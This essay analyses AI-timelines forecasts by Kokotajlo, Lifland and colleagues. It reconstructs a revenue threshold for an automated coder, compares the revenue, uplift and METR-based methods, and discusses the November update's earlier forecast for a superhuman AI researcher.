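Kokotajlo's revenue threshold can be roughly estimated from his other figures. The model's median was December 2027, one month later than his own, and he found that the three methods gave basically the same answer, so the revenue method probably gave a similar date. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion when he made the forecast. If it grew 5- to 7-fold a year, as the authors assumed, it would reach between $550 billion and $870 billion by December 2027 (own calculation). His threshold could be higher than this, because growth in the full model can speed up as AI automates research.

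That is about ten times the figure in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has a run rate of about $70 billion when it gets its superhuman coder in March 2027 (own calculation). Anthropic passed that level around the end of September 2026. If the reconstruction is roughly right, Kokotajlo now expects revenue to grow far more before AI automates coding than it does in the scenario.

A simplified formula shows how the threshold and the growth rate affect the date. If revenue multiplies by a constant factor *g* each year, then

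years to AC = ln(*R*\*/*R*₀) / ln(*g*),

where *R*\* is the revenue at which the AC arrives. The table starts from Anthropic's $81 billion run rate on October 31, 2026. The thresholds are illustrations and are not the authors' own guesses (own calculation).

| Revenue at AC | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| $500 billion | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
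| $1 trillion | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| $5 trillion | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |

With sixfold growth, a threshold of $500 billion puts the AC in early November 2027, and $1 trillion puts it in late March 2028. With threefold growth, the dates are late June 2028 and mid-February 2029. Each doubling of the threshold adds about five months at sixfold growth and about eight at threefold, so the growth rate matters most when the threshold is far away.

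### Why the authors assumed slower growth

Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected growth to slow soon and used a median of 5- to 7-fold a year. If ECI rises 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue then takes 18 to 21 ECI points instead of 15 (own calculation).

They also used the lower rate to account for factors that the fitted curve leaves out. A lab can raise revenue without making its AI more capable, by using more of its chips to serve customers or earning a higher margin on each chip. Neither can continue indefinitely. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so tenfold revenue growth would require 2.5 times as much revenue per dollar of compute every year. Sixfold growth would still require 1.5 times as much (own calculation).

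The choice of Anthropic is another reason to expect slower growth. Anthropic leads because it grew fastest, so its record overstates how quickly the leading lab's revenue usually rises. The highest run rate at any lab rose from OpenAI's $6 billion at the end of 2024 to Anthropic's $81 billion 22 months later, which is only about fourfold a year. If ECI rose by 15 points a year over that period, a tenfold rise in the highest run rate corresponded to an ECI gain of about 24 points (own calculation).

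You and Bye describe one reason the 2026 acceleration might be temporary. Coding agents may have become good enough for widespread use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had turned a niche technology into a popular product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold, to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

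Anthropic's growth slowed more than the authors had assumed. At 5- to 7-fold annual growth, its run rate would have risen from $65 billion at the end of July to between $97 billion and $106 billion at the end of October. It reached $81 billion, which is equivalent to 2.4-fold annual growth. At that rate, revenue would take 2.1 years to reach $500 billion and 2.9 years to reach $1 trillion (own calculation). However, three months are too few to establish a new trend, and October's growth alone was close to the bottom of the authors' range.

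### Problems with a revenue threshold

The authors acknowledged that revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI even if margins and the use of chips stayed the same. The past relationship is based on AI that people use as a tool. An AI that can replace a software team might earn much more per point of capability, or competition might push its price down to just above the cost of running it.

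How a lab divides its chips between research and customers also affects how much revenue it has when it reaches the AC. In AI 2027, OpenBrain devotes a growing share of its chips to research. A real lab that did the same would reach the AC with less revenue than one that sold as much as it could. The right revenue threshold for one company could therefore be several times too high for another with equally good AI.

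A related problem arises if a lab cuts its prices and sales do not rise enough to compensate. The lab then earns less revenue at the same ECI score, which flattens the fitted curve. A given amount of revenue now corresponds to a higher score, so the method forecasts a later date for the AC even though the AI is just as capable as before.

Uplift avoids these problems because it measures AI's effect inside the lab. The authors' simple version assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

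months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028, which matches the date in the app that Lifland and colleagues published.

The forecast date depends less on the uplift assumed at the AC than on the present uplift. Raising the uplift at the AC from 20 to 32, the full model's median, would delay the AC by less than four months. METR had measured a present uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in April. The AC would arrive in May 2029 with a present uplift of 1.2 and in September 2027 with one of 4 (own calculation).

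Anthropic's current revenue run rate, by contrast, is known fairly well, even allowing for the money it pays to cloud partners, but revenue at the AC is a guess about a situation that has never occurred. This makes revenue useful as a second way to forecast dates, but not a more reliable one.

### Agreement among the three methods

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident in the model's forecast. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. He also noted that the pace score implied a similar date.

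The methods use independent data. METR tests models on coding tasks, the uplift estimates come from experiments and staff surveys, and companies report revenue from customers' payments. A flaw in METR's tasks would therefore not affect Anthropic's revenue.

The three methods are much less independent in the rest of the calculation. Each method only sets the capability needed for an AC, and the same model then turns that capability into a date. If the model overestimates future growth in computing power, all three dates will be too early. The three measures have also risen together because better coding agents complete longer tasks, save engineers more time and earn more money.

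The same person also guessed all three thresholds. Someone who expects the AC within about 18 months is likely to choose a revenue level that a lab could reach in about that time, even without calculating the date. The authors admitted they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

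The agreement that impressed Kokotajlo is better evidence that his own guesses were consistent with one another than that the AC will arrive in late 2027. The authors all used the same three methods, but their medians for the AC were up to 26 months apart. Each author's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was wider still. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland had lengthened the model's forecast to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data.

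All of these dates also assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. The authors made this condition explicit in August. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some of the authors had been assuming no such delays. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should expect the AC later than these medians.

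### Revenue in the November update

In November, Lifland and colleagues focused on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI capable enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI. An SAR has to choose and interpret experiments as well as write code, so in the model it comes after the AC. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

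They named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on the company's internal capability index since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

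The authors concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This is consistent with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7 (own calculation). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4%.

| Method in the November update | Predicted date of the SAR |
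|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup reported by AI company staff | mid-2028 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Speedup of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving AI | 2027 |
| August model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate of the speedup | February 2027 |

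None of the methods uses revenue directly, but it may have a small indirect effect on the last one, because the authors kept the August model's range of parameters before selecting the matching simulations. In that model, the SAR comes somewhat later than February 2027 if the simulations must also match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggested faster progress, but the company's sales growth was slowing, and revenue alone would have pushed the forecast later. With a threshold of $700 billion, near the middle of the range reconstructed for Kokotajlo, Anthropic's $81 billion run rate implies an AC in January 2028 at sixfold growth, or in April 2029 at the slower pace since July (own calculation).

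The authors had good reason to trust the internal evidence more for this purpose. A lab can use a new model for research months before selling it, and customers may take longer to adopt it. Revenue can also slow because a rival has released a better product. But the two kinds of evidence together do not fit the August curve, in which revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points. On that curve, a gain of 29 points would raise revenue about 86-fold, whereas Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was only 12 times that of a year earlier (own calculation). Anthropic's internal index may not use exactly the same scale as the ECI, and it includes models that customers could not yet buy. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on using the curve to choose a revenue threshold.

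Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought the authors had moved too far, and put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought much of the change was overdue, because the labs had already been describing faster progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that faster AI research at Anthropic is evidence only about automating AI research. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Going from an SAR to that level may require data from many fields outside AI research, which METR did not study. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a major cause.

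Revenue could be a better measure than research speed of how well AI does other kinds of work, because customers in many industries pay for it. But a total run rate does not separate revenue by type of work. Anthropic's sales grew quickly as businesses adopted Claude Code, so that growth is mostly evidence of progress in coding, which the authors already measure in other ways. Revenue from work such as law, accounting or customer service would be better evidence on the step that Tadepalli doubts.
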